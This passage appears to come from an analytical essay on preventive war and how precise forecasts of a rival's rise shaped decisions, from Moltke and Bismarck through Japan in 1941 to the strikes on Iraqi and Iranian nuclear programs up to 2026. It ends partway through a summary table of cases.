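Germany defeated France in 1871, but France recovered quickly and began to reorganize its army. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, calculated that the reform would add 144,000 soldiers and give France 19 army corps to Germany's 18. *Haunted by the Preventive War Paradox* (Silverstone 2016) recounts that Moltke concluded in 1875 that France would be ready for war by 1877, and that waiting until then would mean another 100,000 German deaths. He urged an attack. Chancellor Otto von Bismarck was worried enough to stop exports of horses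 to France, but he did not go to war. Talk of war alone had led the British prime minister to look into an alliance with Russia to contain Germany.

In November 1887 Moltke and his deputy, Alfred von Waldersee, asked the emperor to attack Russia that winter. Germany was rearming with repeating rifles and new artillery, and officials expected its advantage to peak in 1888. Friedrich von Holstein, a foreign ministry counselor, wrote in his diary that the generals thought "1889 will be a particularly unfavorable year". Moltke and Waldersee also warned the emperor in their memo that Russia was "arming for immediate war", which is an argument for preemption.

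Bismarck refused, and said that if Austria attacked Russia on its own, it would fight alone. His refusal is often attributed to a belief that nobody can foresee the future well enough to justify such a war. His memoirs do say that nobody can see the cards of Providence far enough ahead to act on such calculations. He came close to the same argument in *We Germans Fear God and Nothing Else in the World!*, a speech to parliament in February 1888, in which he was content to let providence decide "whether a war in the meanwhile may not become unnecessary after all". If the government called a war unavoidable, he expected ordinary Germans to ask, "Are you so sure? Who can tell?"

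This argument rests on option value and works only if delay does little harm. Bismarck told parliament that Germany could defend itself even if an attack came at a worse moment. He was also hedging, since the speech supported a bill to strengthen the army, and in June 1887 he had signed a secret treaty in which Germany and Russia promised each other neutrality in most wars.

Silverstone finds that Bismarck opposed preventive war mainly because he feared that, after a German victory, other powers would unite against Germany and Russia would be "filled with hatred and desire for revenge". He agreed that Germany's position was getting worse and never questioned the generals' confidence that they could win a war fought soon.

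A better forecast of Russia's strength would not have answered this objection. In the strike example, a state that could learn nothing more attacked if it put the chance of the rival's rise above 40 percent. Suppose a successful strike also has a 30 percent chance of creating a hostile coalition, which would add 100 to the state's losses. The average loss from striking rises from 40 to 70, and the state should attack only if it puts the chance of the rise above 70 percent.

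Bismarck had no objection in principle to striking first. In a speech of November 1871, quoted in *The War Scare of 1875* (Stone, 2010), he called "defence through offence" common and usually effective, especially for a country with several exposed borders. The hostile reaction abroad in 1875 seems to have hardened him against striking first.

### Germany from 1912 to 1914

On December 8, 1912, Kaiser Wilhelm II summoned his military chiefs after learning that Britain would help France if Germany attacked it. Moltke's nephew, also named Helmuth von Moltke, now led the General Staff. *The “War Council”* (Müller, 1912), an entry from an admiral's diary, records that Moltke considered war inevitable and "the sooner, the better". Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the navy's building program, preferred to wait a year and a half. Moltke replied that the navy would not be ready even then, and that the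 army's position would keep getting worse because Germany's opponents could afford to arm faster.

Tirpitz expected delay to improve the navy's chances, while Moltke expected it to reduce the army's. Even with an exact forecast for each service, the Kaiser would still have had to decide which service mattered more before choosing when to fight.

Müller complained that the meeting had "almost no results", because Moltke had not proposed an ultimatum that would provoke Russia or France. Historians still argue about his diary entry. In *Dress rehearsal in December*, John Röhl writes that few documents on imperial Germany have caused as much of a stir. The year and a half that Tirpitz had asked for ended in June 1914, when Germany finished widening the Kiel Canal for its largest battleships. Some historians therefore believe that the meeting postponed a war that those present already intended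 to start. But the crisis that led to war began with the assassination of the heir to the Austrian throne, which nobody in Berlin had arranged.

In 1912 Moltke forecast that Germany's position would worsen, but he gave no date. Russia then adopted a program to enlarge its peacetime army by roughly 40 percent by 1917, which gave the forecast a date. French loans were also helping Russia build railways toward the German frontier. The German war plan depended on defeating France in about six weeks, before most of the Russian army could arrive, so these railways threatened the whole plan. Levy notes that German generals expected to be able to defeat Russia by itself for years to come. But they feared that by 1917 they could no longer fight Russia and France together.

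According to Roads to the Great War (2021), Moltke told his Austrian counterpart, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, in May 1914 that "to wait meant to lessen our chances". The same month, he told the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Russia would finish arming in two or three years, and that he saw no alternative to a preventive war while Germany could still come through it fairly well. According to Schools History's *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war*, the Kaiser repeated this analysis to the banker Max Warburg on June 21, a week before the assassination. Ferguson also traces the same idea in the chancellor's circle and the diplomatic service.

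In a memo to the chancellor on July 29, Moltke (1914) warned that the military situation was getting less favorable "by the day" because Germany's neighbors had begun preparing to mobilize. His timescale had shrunk, and his reasoning had moved from prevention to something much closer to preemption.

The original hypothesis does not easily explain the timing. If Germany's leaders were sure that the window would stay open until 1917 and that waiting would do them no harm, they should have waited until about 1916, as in the earlier result for a known closing date. They went to war in 1914. Moltke's explanation was that Germany's chances were shrinking every year, and in the model it is better to strike at once if the expected losses from a strike rise fast enough.

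Another possible explanation is that Germany needed a suitable crisis. Its leaders wanted Austria committed to the war and insisted on letting Russia mobilize first, so that the German public would see the war as defensive. Suppose such a crisis has a 30 percent chance of arising in any year, and the window has two years left. A government that lets one crisis pass then has a 49 percent chance of not getting another before the window closes, even though it knows the closing date.

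### Copeland's reading of 1914

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that Germany's leaders preferred a war across the continent to a limited war in which Austria punished Serbia. They saw perhaps their last good chance to fight before Russia became too strong. Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues debate this view in *New Light on 1914?* (2017).

Marc Trachtenberg agrees that Germany's war was preventive but finds similar thinking among French and Russian leaders, so he does not think this motive shows that Germany was mainly responsible. Copeland replies that France and Russia wanted to keep the existing order or negotiate. In his view, they mobilized because they thought war was days away, while Germany was trying to prevent a decline still years away.

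Stephen Schuker also blames Germany, but he doubts that its leaders had studied their position carefully. They had no intelligence that Russia would turn hostile once it had rebuilt its army. In his view, a vague threat at some indefinite time does not justify calling the war preventive. Robert Jervis thinks German fears of a rearmed Russia do not look unreasonable.

Schuker's criticism separates Germany's forecast of Russia's army, which was fairly precise, from its forecast of what Russia would do with that army, which was very poor. In Fearon's theory, the poor forecast need not have prevented war, because fear of a stronger rival's later demands is enough to cause one. But Moltke spoke mainly of a war that Germany would have to fight later on worse terms, and the likelihood of that war depended on Russia's intentions.

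Russia's behavior is also hard to reconcile with Copeland's account. The American Interest's *Danger Falling Powers* (2018) argues that a state whose position is steadily improving has good reason to avoid confrontation. Levy asks why Russia confronted Germany in 1914 instead of delaying until the Russian army was ready, if Germany had such a strong motive to attack. Russian leaders may not have shared Germany's forecast, or they may have thought that abandoning Serbia would be too damaging.

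### Japan in 1941

In July 1941 Japan sent troops into southern French Indochina. The United States froze Japanese assets and cut off the oil trade, which had supplied about four-fifths of Japan's oil. Osami Nagano, the chief of the Naval General Staff, told the emperor that oil stocks would last two years, or eighteen months if Japan went to war. By October he was telling colleagues that the navy was burning 400 tons of oil an hour, which comes to about 3.5 million tons a year.

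Japan's leaders agreed in 1941 that oil was running out, but their forecasts were less exact than they sounded and differed by more than a year. In September Teiichi Suzuki, who ran the government's planning board, warned that liquid fuel could run out by the following June or July, even with strict controls on civilian use. In November Prime Minister Hideki Tojo estimated that the military's supply would run out in two years.

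The Japanese navy also forecast that its fleet would shrink relative to the American one, from about 70 percent of its size in 1941 to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. Its planners could predict this because the US Congress had voted in 1940 to enlarge the American fleet by about 70 percent, and large warships take years to build.

On these figures, Japan would have lost only about 7 percent of its relative naval strength in the first year of waiting, 23 percent in the second and 40 percent in the third. The fleet forecast alone gave it a reason to act by 1942 or 1943, but not in December 1941. The oil shortage brought the date forward, and the planners also wanted to begin before winter storms and the monsoon made landings harder.

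Nobutaka Ike's *Japan's Decision for War* (1967) translates the records of the meetings where Japanese leaders debated this. On November 1 the finance minister, Okinori Kaya, asked whether Japan could win if it avoided war now and the American fleet attacked three years later. Nagano said that nobody knew. Kaya doubted that the Americans would attack at all, and the foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, agreed with him. Nagano answered that the future was uncertain and that Japan could take nothing for granted. Kaya then asked when Japan could fight and win, and Nagano replied, "Now! The time for war will not come later!"

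The ministers had little doubt that American power would grow, but they disagreed over whether the United States would use it to attack. Kaya and Togo thought this uncertainty made war unnecessary, while Nagano thought it made waiting dangerous.

They knew even less about the war itself. Nagano would not promise victory beyond the first two years. Levy notes that weaker states rarely start preventive wars against stronger ones whose lead is growing, and treats Japan as an important exception. Fearon's model allows for such a case. With δ at 0.9, a state with only a 30 percent chance of winning, for which war costs 0.1 per period, should still attack if it expects to lose more than about 9 points. Levy also sees Japan's choice as a good example of leaders taking large risks to avoid a loss. Tojo feared that Japan would become "a third-class nation after two or three years if we just sat tight".

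Unlike Russia's army program, the oil shortage was open to negotiation, since the United States wanted Japan to withdraw its troops from China and Indochina. To Japan's leaders, that meant abandoning a decade of conquest, and they would still have depended on a supplier that could stop the oil again. This is a commitment problem, but it arose partly from Japan's own aims. In his account of 1941, as summarized in Levy's journal symposium, Copeland stresses the restrictive trade policies that followed the Depression and cut Japan off from badly needed resources.

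### A rival whose future is unclear

David Edelstein's *Over the Horizon* (2017) examines why rising and declining powers often cooperate. In Georgetown College's interview *Summer Reading* (2018), Edelstein says that scholars expect these powers to compete, but that he found a lot of cooperation between them, especially early on. According to the summary of his explanation in Takshashila Institution's *Why Great Powers Procrastinate*, a rising power may falter or turn out to be friendly, so a state that confronts it early accepts definite losses to stop a threat that may never appear, and gives up the benefits of cooperation in the meantime. States become more competitive when the rising power's behavior convinces them that its intentions are hostile.

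The earlier strike example left out the benefits of cooperation. In that example, a state with even odds of facing a threat and a 30 percent chance of learning in time had a payoff 2.5 lower from waiting than from striking immediately. If it could gain more than 2.5 by cooperating while it waited, it should wait.

One of Edelstein's four cases is Germany after the First World War. In a summary on a blog by Zeringue (2017), Edelstein writes that Britain was too focused on its immediate economic problems to deal with a possible long-term threat from Germany. Gustav Stresemann, the German foreign minister, saw that early aggression would damage Germany's long-term goals. He reassured the other powers, and they eased the pressure the Treaty of Versailles had put on Germany. Most of them turned to competition only after Hitler took power.

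This fits the claim that a vague forecast favors waiting, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Britain cared little about the distant future. Such a government will cooperate with a rising rival even if it has a perfect forecast. Britain's preoccupation with its economy suggests this kind of impatience at least as much as it suggests doubt about Germany.

France also complicates the case. It faced the same uncertainty about Germany's future, but in 1923 it occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, after Germany fell behind on reparations. The official reason was debt, though French fears of a German recovery also played a part. France shared a border with Germany and had fought most of the First World War on its own soil, which may have made a future threat feel more immediate.

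Albert Wolf, reviewing David M. Edelstein's *Over the Horizon* for the Modern War Institute, objects that the book gives no way to measure how far ahead leaders were looking. Without such a measure, it is easy to infer from leaders' cooperation that they had short time horizons, and then use those horizons to explain why they cooperated.

Stresemann's policy contributed to the vagueness by giving other governments less reason to think about where German power might lead. The Russian program of 1914 and the American shipbuilding law of 1940 were much harder to disguise because both countries had announced what they would build.

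### Did the forecasts drive the decisions?

A forecast drove a decision only if a different forecast would have led to a different choice. Japan offers the best evidence of a forecast having this effect. After the embargo stopped its oil, naval leaders who had been wary of fighting the United States became much readier to do so, and falling oil stocks dominated their meetings. But the government had already decided on July 2, weeks before the embargo, to advance southward even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States.

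The German evidence is more mixed. Moltke wanted war "the sooner, the better" in 1912, before he had a date for Germany's decline. The Russian program gave him a stronger argument for a policy he already supported. It may have mattered more to civilians such as the chancellor, who had not been pressing for war. According to *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg Monarchy, the political leadership did not share Moltke's view. The book also reports that he demanded the conscription of every German fit to serve, which gave him an obvious reason to make his forecast alarming.

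The forecasts also helped leaders persuade the public. At the 1912 meeting, Moltke wanted more popular support for a war against Russia, and the Kaiser agreed to use the press to build it. A leader who already wants a war can use a precise date to persuade others, even if it played no part in his own decision.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Moltke the Elder was right that France was rebuilding its army, but France did not start a war of revenge in 1877. The attack he expected from Russia in 1887 did not come either, and Germany and Russia stayed at peace for almost 27 years. The generals were more accurate about the long-term danger of a war on two fronts, because France and Russia formed an alliance in 1894. By then Bismarck had left office, and his successors had let his treaty with Russia lapse.

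The forecast for 1917 cannot be checked, because the war changed the conditions it described. But the Russian army was already faster and weaker in August 1914 than German planners had assumed. It invaded East Prussia in mid-August, weeks earlier than the German plan allowed for, and was then crushed at Tannenberg. Counts of soldiers and railway lines were a poor guide to how well the army would fight.

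Japan's planners were right that the United States would build a far larger navy, though their attack helped cause this by prompting an even bigger building program. Their precise forecast of decline under peace had led them to compare it with a much less accurate forecast of war. They expected to lose at most about a million tons of merchant shipping a year, but in 1944 Japan lost nearly four times as much and could bring home little of the oil it had seized in Southeast Asia.

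### The warnings that history forgets

Historians have spent a century looking for the causes of the First World War, so they have read Moltke's remarks from May 1914 very closely. An equally exact warning from a general would have attracted much less attention if no war had followed. Suppose leaders received 20 dated warnings and war followed 4 of them. If historians know about all 4 of those warnings but only 4 of the other 16, they will conclude that war follows a dated warning half the time, when the real figure is one in five.

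The warnings of 1875 and 1887 help correct this, though people remember them partly because Bismarck is famous. Other cases also help. In 1936 Britain and France knew Germany was rearming but decided not to fight when it sent troops into the Rhineland. Levy cites Silverstone's argument that they feared a preventive war would divide their publics and leave an unstable peace even if they won. After 1945, American officials also debated and rejected preventive attacks on nuclear rivals.

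Comparing warnings from the same institution avoids some of the problem. The German General Staff gave dated warnings in 1875, 1887 and 1914, and only the last led to war. The forecasts were similar in kind, but Bismarck wanted to overrule his generals and had the authority to do it, while in 1914 the chancellor and the Kaiser accepted much of the generals' reasoning.

Three warnings are too few to estimate how often such forecasts lead to war. If each dated warning had a 10 percent chance of causing a war, exactly one of the three would do so about 24 percent of the time. If the chance were 70 percent, the same result would occur about 19 percent of the time, so the German record is very weak evidence for one rate over the other.

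## Decisions about nuclear programs since 1945

A government watching a rival's nuclear program needs to forecast when the rival will get the bomb and how much difference it will make. Since 1945, governments have sometimes forecast one well and the other poorly, so their decisions help separate the effects of precision in each forecast.

### The first Soviet bomb

In June 1946 President Harry Truman wrote in a note to himself, "Get plenty of Atomic Bombs on hand—drop one on ...". Only the United States had nuclear weapons at the time. Truman knew that the Soviet Union was working to build its own, but he did nothing to stop it.

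American officials broadly agreed about how much a Soviet bomb would shift the balance of power. It would cancel a large American advantage, leave the weak Western armies in Europe more exposed, and open the United States itself to surprise attack. Officials disagreed about when the Soviets would have one. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, had warned in 1944 that another country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, gave estimates of up to twenty years. According to Bas and Coe, the intelligence agencies' consensus in the later 1940s was that the first Soviet test would most likely come by 1953, with a small chance of one in 1951 or 1952. The Soviets tested their first bomb on August 29, 1949.

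The agencies had little information about the Soviet program and did not know how many secrets Soviet spies had taken from the American one. Some analysts also wrongly believed that the United States had cornered the market for uranium.

Bas and Coe argue that the United States refrained from a preventive strike partly because officials expected the Soviet bomb to come later than it did. A government that expects four or five more safe years has no reason to start a war now. As evidence, they note that the United States cut its forces sharply after 1945 and began a large build-up only after the Soviet test and the start of the Korean War. It then reached the strength it wanted in about two years, so officials could have started the build-up in 1946 if they had expected a Soviet bomb in 1949.

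The usual explanation for why the United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear program is that it was too weak. It had few bombs, a small army in Europe and too little intelligence to find the Soviet plants. If Bas and Coe are right, the forecast caused some of that weakness. Other historians think that American leaders rejected a surprise attack on moral grounds. Bas and Coe accept that their model cannot settle the matter. The historian Michael Gordin, whom they cite, thinks military weakness mattered most, but he also thinks that the "lengthy estimate" discouraged a strike.

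The case fits the hypothesis less well than it first appears, because the lateness of the estimate favored waiting more than its vagueness did. Suppose a state attacks once the chance of a rival's bomb in the coming year reaches 20 percent. A vague forecast, with equal chances for every year from 1946 to 1955, reaches that level in 1951. A forecast with a 5 percent chance in 1951, 10 percent in 1952 and most of the rest in 1953 does not reach it until 1953. If the threshold is 6 percent, as in the earlier example of a state that expects small losses from war, the state attacks in 1946 under the vague forecast.

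The Soviet government also made the end of the American monopoly hard to exploit by delaying its first test until it had enough material for more bombs. It did not want the Americans to learn of the first bomb while it was the only one. Bas and Coe add that Stalin grew bolder after the test and approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. Declining states fear this kind of harder bargaining, but the Communist victory in China may have encouraged Stalin as much as the bomb did.

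### The danger year of 1954

After the test, American planners had a much more exact forecast. In April 1950 officials led by Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, completed a secret strategy paper called NSC-68. It estimated that the Soviet stockpile would grow from 10 to 20 bombs in mid-1950 to 200 in mid-1954. With 200 bombs, the Soviet Union could do grave damage to the United States in a surprise attack. That made 1954 the deadline for an American strike, because a later one would risk intolerable retaliation. The estimate was fairly good, since historians now put the Soviet stockpile in 1954 at about 150.

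According to the hypothesis, such a precise date should have pushed the United States to strike in 1953 or early 1954. Nitze's group considered war but rejected it because they doubted that an atomic attack would make the Soviet government surrender and expected the Soviet army to overrun most of Europe and Asia in response. They also thought that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. They recommended a rapid military build-up as a hedge instead.

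The earlier model allows for this. A state that knows its closing date knows how long it can safely wait, but it still has to decide whether a strike is worth making. In the strike example, the state lost 100 if the rival rose, so it should not make a strike that would lose it 120, even on the last day of the window.

Some officials still wanted a war. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly urged the country to consider starting one, and the administration disowned him. In September 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower wondered, in a memo to his secretary of state, whether duty to future generations might require beginning a war at the best available moment. He had decided against it by August 1954, when he told reporters that preventive war was impossible. The security policy he approved in January 1955 ruled it out.

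After China entered the Korean War in late 1950, the Joint Chiefs of Staff moved the predicted year of greatest danger up from 1954 to 1952, which suggests that the date served partly as a deadline for military spending. Eisenhower dropped the idea of a single danger year and planned for a rivalry that would last decades.

### China's test in 1964

By the early 1960s American officials expected China to become the fifth nuclear power. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes how seriously President John F. Kennedy considered stopping it. The options included attacking Chinese facilities with tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy them. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about Chinese nuclear weapons. Khrushchev showed no interest in joint action.

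By August 1964 the date of China's first nuclear test was much clearer than it had been a year earlier. American intelligence reported that the test site could be ready in about two months, but analysts still thought a test more likely after the end of the year because they believed China did not yet have enough nuclear material. In late September Secretary of State Dean Rusk said publicly that a test might come soon, and China carried it out on October 16.

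The United States let China's nuclear test happen because officials had come to expect only a small shift in power. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded in a study that spring that a Chinese bomb would not greatly change the military balance in Asia. The United States would still have overwhelming nuclear superiority, and China would invite its own destruction if it used the weapon first. He thought the threat did not justify an attack that would cause serious political damage or carry large military risks. In September, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike.

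Fuhrmann gives a different reason, that officials thought the military consequences of an attack would be too severe. The two explanations are compatible, because a state weighs the harm it expects from a war against the size of the shift in power that the war would prevent. As in Bas and Coe's model of how weapons spread, a small enough shift is not worth a war even when it is certain, so a better forecast of when it will happen cannot change the decision.

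Kennedy and Johnson faced the same Chinese nuclear program a year apart. Johnson knew more about when China would first test a bomb but was less inclined to attack, which suggests that the expected size of the threat mattered more than the precision of the date. But he was also running for election as the candidate of restraint while the war in Vietnam was growing, so he had political reasons to welcome a study that made the threat look small.

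### Fueling the reactor at Osirak

Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor comes closest to fitting the hypothesis. Israel had tried for years to slow the project by other means. In 1977 it proposed joint strikes to Iran, which declined, and in April 1979 Israeli agents blew up equipment for the reactor in a French port. The journalist Ronen Bergman's *Will Israel Attack Iran* (2012) reports that Iraq repaired the damage within a year. Iranian jets hit the reactor in September 1980, soon after Iraq invaded Iran, but did little harm.

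In late 1980 Israel learned that France had shipped fuel rods to Baghdad and that Iraq was about to load them into the reactor. The Israeli government later said it had expected the reactor to start operating at the beginning of July or September 1981. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on June 7.

Nobody had a comparable date for an Iraqi bomb. Fuhrmann writes that Iraq was not close to building one, and the reactor was under international inspection. But Prime Minister Menachem Begin said he would not have bombed a running reactor, because doing so could have spread radiation over Baghdad. Israel therefore struck at its last opportunity, before the earlier of the reactor's two possible starting dates. If the dates were equally likely, waiting past the first would have meant a 50 percent chance of being too late, far more than the 12 percent that the state in the earlier example could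 tolerate.

Israel also faced a national election on June 30. Begin feared that his opponent, Shimon Peres, would not order the raid if he won. The two deadlines were too close together to tell from the date of the attack which mattered more.

After the raid, Begin said that Saddam Hussein would have built "three, four, five bombs" and that another Holocaust would have followed. Leaders who expect a loss that large find even a small risk of striking too late unacceptable.

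The raid made later forecasts harder. Israel had been able to watch Iraq build one large reactor, but Iraq then built up a secret program at many sites. During the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft missed some Iraqi nuclear facilities because the United States did not know they existed or where they were.

### Two clocks for Iran

When Israeli intelligence confirmed in 2002 that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, some Israeli officials wanted to bomb it immediately. Prime Minister Ariel Sharon instead had the information leaked to an Iranian opposition group, which made it public, and international inspectors then visited the site. Because Israel waited, the other powers gained years of direct observation.

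By late 2011, Defense Minister Ehud Barak was warning that Iran would soon enter the "zone of immunity" described earlier, but he accepted that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not ordered a weapon. In remarks quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that Khamenei first wanted more enriched uranium, more sites and better protection. Israel therefore had no firm date for a bomb, since Khamenei might never order one, but it could be fairly definite about when Iran would reach the zone of immunity, because other countries could watch the tunnels and machinery on which that depended.

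Bergman reported that in January 2012 Israel expected Iran's nuclear program to be able to withstand an Israeli attack in about nine months and an American one in about fifteen. Defense Secretary Leon Panetta told Barak that Israel could give Iran only "a black eye", while the United States could "deliver the knockout punch". It was uncertain whether even the United States could do this, because Israeli intelligence thought the underground plant at Fordow was already too deep for any American bomb.

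Israel and the United States also disagreed about what a strike had to prevent. As Daniel Sobelman explains in *Restraining an Ally* (2018), Israel wanted to stop Iran from reaching the point where it could build a bomb quickly if it chose. President Barack Obama drew the line at actually building one. The two governments could therefore agree on almost every fact and still have very different deadlines for a strike. Obama also had other reasons to wait, including two wars, a weak economy and an election.

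Barak was not sure that the United States would strike before its own window closed. He told Obama that "there are no future contracts in statesmanship", because any president would decide according to American interests at the time. This is a commitment problem between allies. Suppose Israel would lose 40 by striking alone now, 20 if the United States struck later and 100 if nobody did. Israel should rely on the United States only if it thinks the chance of an American strike is above 75 percent.

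Waiting also gave Israel time to learn whether new sanctions were working. Makovsky wrote for the Washington Institute that Israel would presumably try to find this out before it lost the ability to attack. In February 2012, The Independent reported Barak's warning that those who said "later" might find that "later is too late". That same month, according to RUSI's *How Israelis Differ on Dealing with Iran*, Panetta reportedly saw a strong likelihood that Israel would strike in April, May or June. Bergman predicted a strike sometime in 2012. Both men assumed that Israel would act before it lost the ability to do so, but Israel did not strike that year.

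Part of the explanation is that Barak's warnings had a second purpose. Sobelman argues that Israel created a war scare to make the United States impose harsher sanctions and commit to using force. In 2011, the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, received an order to be ready for an attack within 15 days and suspected it was a signal to Washington. Israeli leaders knew that the Americans were watching their air force prepare. But even the national security adviser believed Israeli leaders were serious, so the evidence does not show that the threat was a pure bluff.

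Israeli officials also disagreed about what a strike would achieve. The air force's supporters expected a strike to set the program back three to five years. Rafi Eitan, a veteran intelligence officer and former minister, answered, "Not even three months." Most security chiefs opposed attacking alone. The United States tightened sanctions and began secret talks with Iran, which led to the 2015 agreement that limited the program. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, which removed many of its limits.

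### The strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities on June 13, 2025, more than twelve years after the program was supposed to become immune to attack. The United States soon joined. Murphy (2026), in *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, reports that the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating.

A window that seems to have closed can open again. Israel had damaged Iran's air defenses in 2024 and badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon. This time the United States also used its heaviest bombs. In the earlier model, missing the window meant a permanent loss of 100. If there is instead a 40 percent chance that the window will reopen in time for a strike that brings a loss of 50, the average loss from missing it falls to 80, and the annual risk of closure that the state can tolerate rises from 12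 percent to about 18 percent.

Israel officially explained its June 2025 attack on Iran in a letter from Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar to the UN Security Council, carried in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*. Sa'ar called the operation "the last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons. He also described an imminent threat of Iranian attack, which is an argument for preemption. His only dated forecast concerned missiles. He said Iran planned to make 10,000 of them within three years. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had said on the first day of the attack that Iran could have a nuclear weapon within a year, or within a few months.

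Murphy notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the UN, had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons program. But Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, a short step from the 90 percent used in weapons. Iran could have reduced the time it would need to build a bomb without having decided to build one.

Iran's weakened defenses may explain the timing of Israel's attack better than any estimate of when Iran would have a bomb. The Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* quotes Defense Minister Israel Katz as saying that Iran was "more exposed than ever" to strikes on its nuclear facilities. If Israel expected Iran to rebuild those defenses, an attack would soon become much harder. In the earlier model, that can justify striking at once even when a strike would remain possible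 for years.

### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, within nine months of the "last window," and killed Khamenei. In an address printed in the Associated Press' *Trump urges Iranians to ‘take over your government’* (2026), President Donald Trump accused Iran of continuing its nuclear program and planning missiles that could reach the United States. He also called on Iranians to overthrow their government.

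Netanyahu again justified the timing by citing a deadline. He told Fox News on March 2 that Iran was building underground bunkers that would make its missile and nuclear programs "immune within months", after which "no action could be taken in the future". He repeated the argument on March 12, according to remarks published by the Center for Israel Education (2026).

Hall and Schneid (2026) report that Tulsi Gabbard, the U.S. director of national intelligence, told the Senate in written testimony on March 18 that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since the 2025 strikes. Netanyahu could still have been right about the bunkers, since a government can dig before it installs any equipment. But if both accounts were accurate, Iran was a few months from protecting a program that could not yet enrich uranium. Trump's appeal to the Iranian public also suggests a broader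 aim than stopping a bomb. A government that wants to bring down its rival may attack when the rival looks weak, regardless of its forecast for the nuclear program.

The short interval between the two campaigns suggests that a strike may only delay a program, in which case the state has to repeat it for as long as the threat lasts. In the example with a closing date, the state loses 40 with each strike, and the threat has a 15 percent chance per year of disappearing. The average total loss from repeated strikes is about 50 if each gains ten years, about 72 if each gains five, and about 104 if each gains three. The last figure is more than the state would lose by letting the rival rise. The disagreement in 2012 over whether a strike would gain three months or five years was therefore at least as important as the disagreement over the closing date.

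The 2025 strikes also made Iran's nuclear progress harder to forecast. Until then, the IAEA had access to all of Iran's declared nuclear sites. Murphy (2026) reports in *IAEA calls on Iran to 're-engage' as West pressures it with resolution* that a year after the strikes, Iran had still not told the agency what had happened to the bombed sites or the uranium stored there. An attacker that can no longer see the program has no warning when it is about to succeed. As the earlier examples showed, a state tends to strike at once when the closing date is unknown and the closing risk is high. This may have contributed to the second attack, though neither government gave it as a reason.

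Netanyahu had promised "quick and decisive action". In August 2026, *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (Ynet, 2026) cited experts who warned that Iran might still have enough enriched uranium for up to ten bombs if it were processed further. In October, Vice President JD Vance was still demanding a "meaningful" cut in Iran's enrichment capacity as a condition for ending the war. In November, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reported that Trump thought new attacks "highly unlikely" if the talks made progress.

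By early December the talks had stalled. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports continued exchanges of fire despite a memorandum the two countries signed in June to end the war. The United States says it is blockading Iranian ports, and Iran claims control of the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil. As in Japan in 1941, leaders who were confident about what would happen if they waited were much less accurate in predicting the war itself.

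### What predicts an attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) made the first large statistical study of these decisions. They collected every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They compared these cases with the many pairs of countries and years in which no such attack was considered, to see which conditions made one more likely.

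Attacks were more likely when a government thought its rival might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive once it had them. In a later chapter, Fuhrmann identifies two main sources of this fear: a history of violent conflict between the two states and a highly authoritarian government in the state with the program. Israel bombed the reactor of Iraq, which had fought it in 1948 and 1973, but did not attack the nuclear plants of Algeria, with which it had never fought a major war. Every attack on a state without nuclear weapons targeted a non-democracy. However, many democracies that sought a bomb, such as Britain and France, were allies of the country best able to stop them, so alliances may explain part of this pattern.

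Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deterred states from attacking nuclear programs. This is hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann's own account of the cases. India planned to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s but held back partly because officials expected condemnation. In 2007, President George W. Bush refused Israel's request that the United States bomb Syria's reactor because he feared "severe blowback", and Israel bombed it instead.

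Perhaps fear of the rival determines whether leaders consider an attack, while what they expect to lose by attacking determines whether they go through with it. Leaders who have decided against an attack for other reasons may also find it convenient to cite those expected losses. There have been too few attacks to be sure. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen since 1941, but many took place during existing wars, so the attacker did not have to decide whether to start one. Examples include the Allied raids on a plant in occupied Norway and the strikes of the Iran-Iraq War.

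The study does not measure how soon governments expected a bomb or how sure they were of the date. Bas and Coe's data do include expected dates, and show that governments were far more likely to consider attacking when a bomb seemed near. Hostility may therefore better explain which programs come under threat, and the expected date may better explain when.

In six of the seven decisions below, officials had a fairly definite date. Only three of those six ended in an attack, so a definite date alone is a poor predictor of attack. Israel took part in all three attacks and described each threat as existential, but it said much the same in 2012, when it did not attack.

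| Decision | Precision of date | Precision of size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, to 1949 | Low; the consensus was 1953, four years late | Fairly high; officials agreed it would be large | No strike |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1950–54 | High; 1954, briefly moved to 1952 | Fairly high; about 200 bombs | Military build-up |
| United States and China, 1963–64 | High by autumn 1964 | Low at first; officials later agreed it would be small | No strike |
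| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | High for fueling the reactor, low for a bomb | Low, but feared as existential | Strike weeks before fueling |
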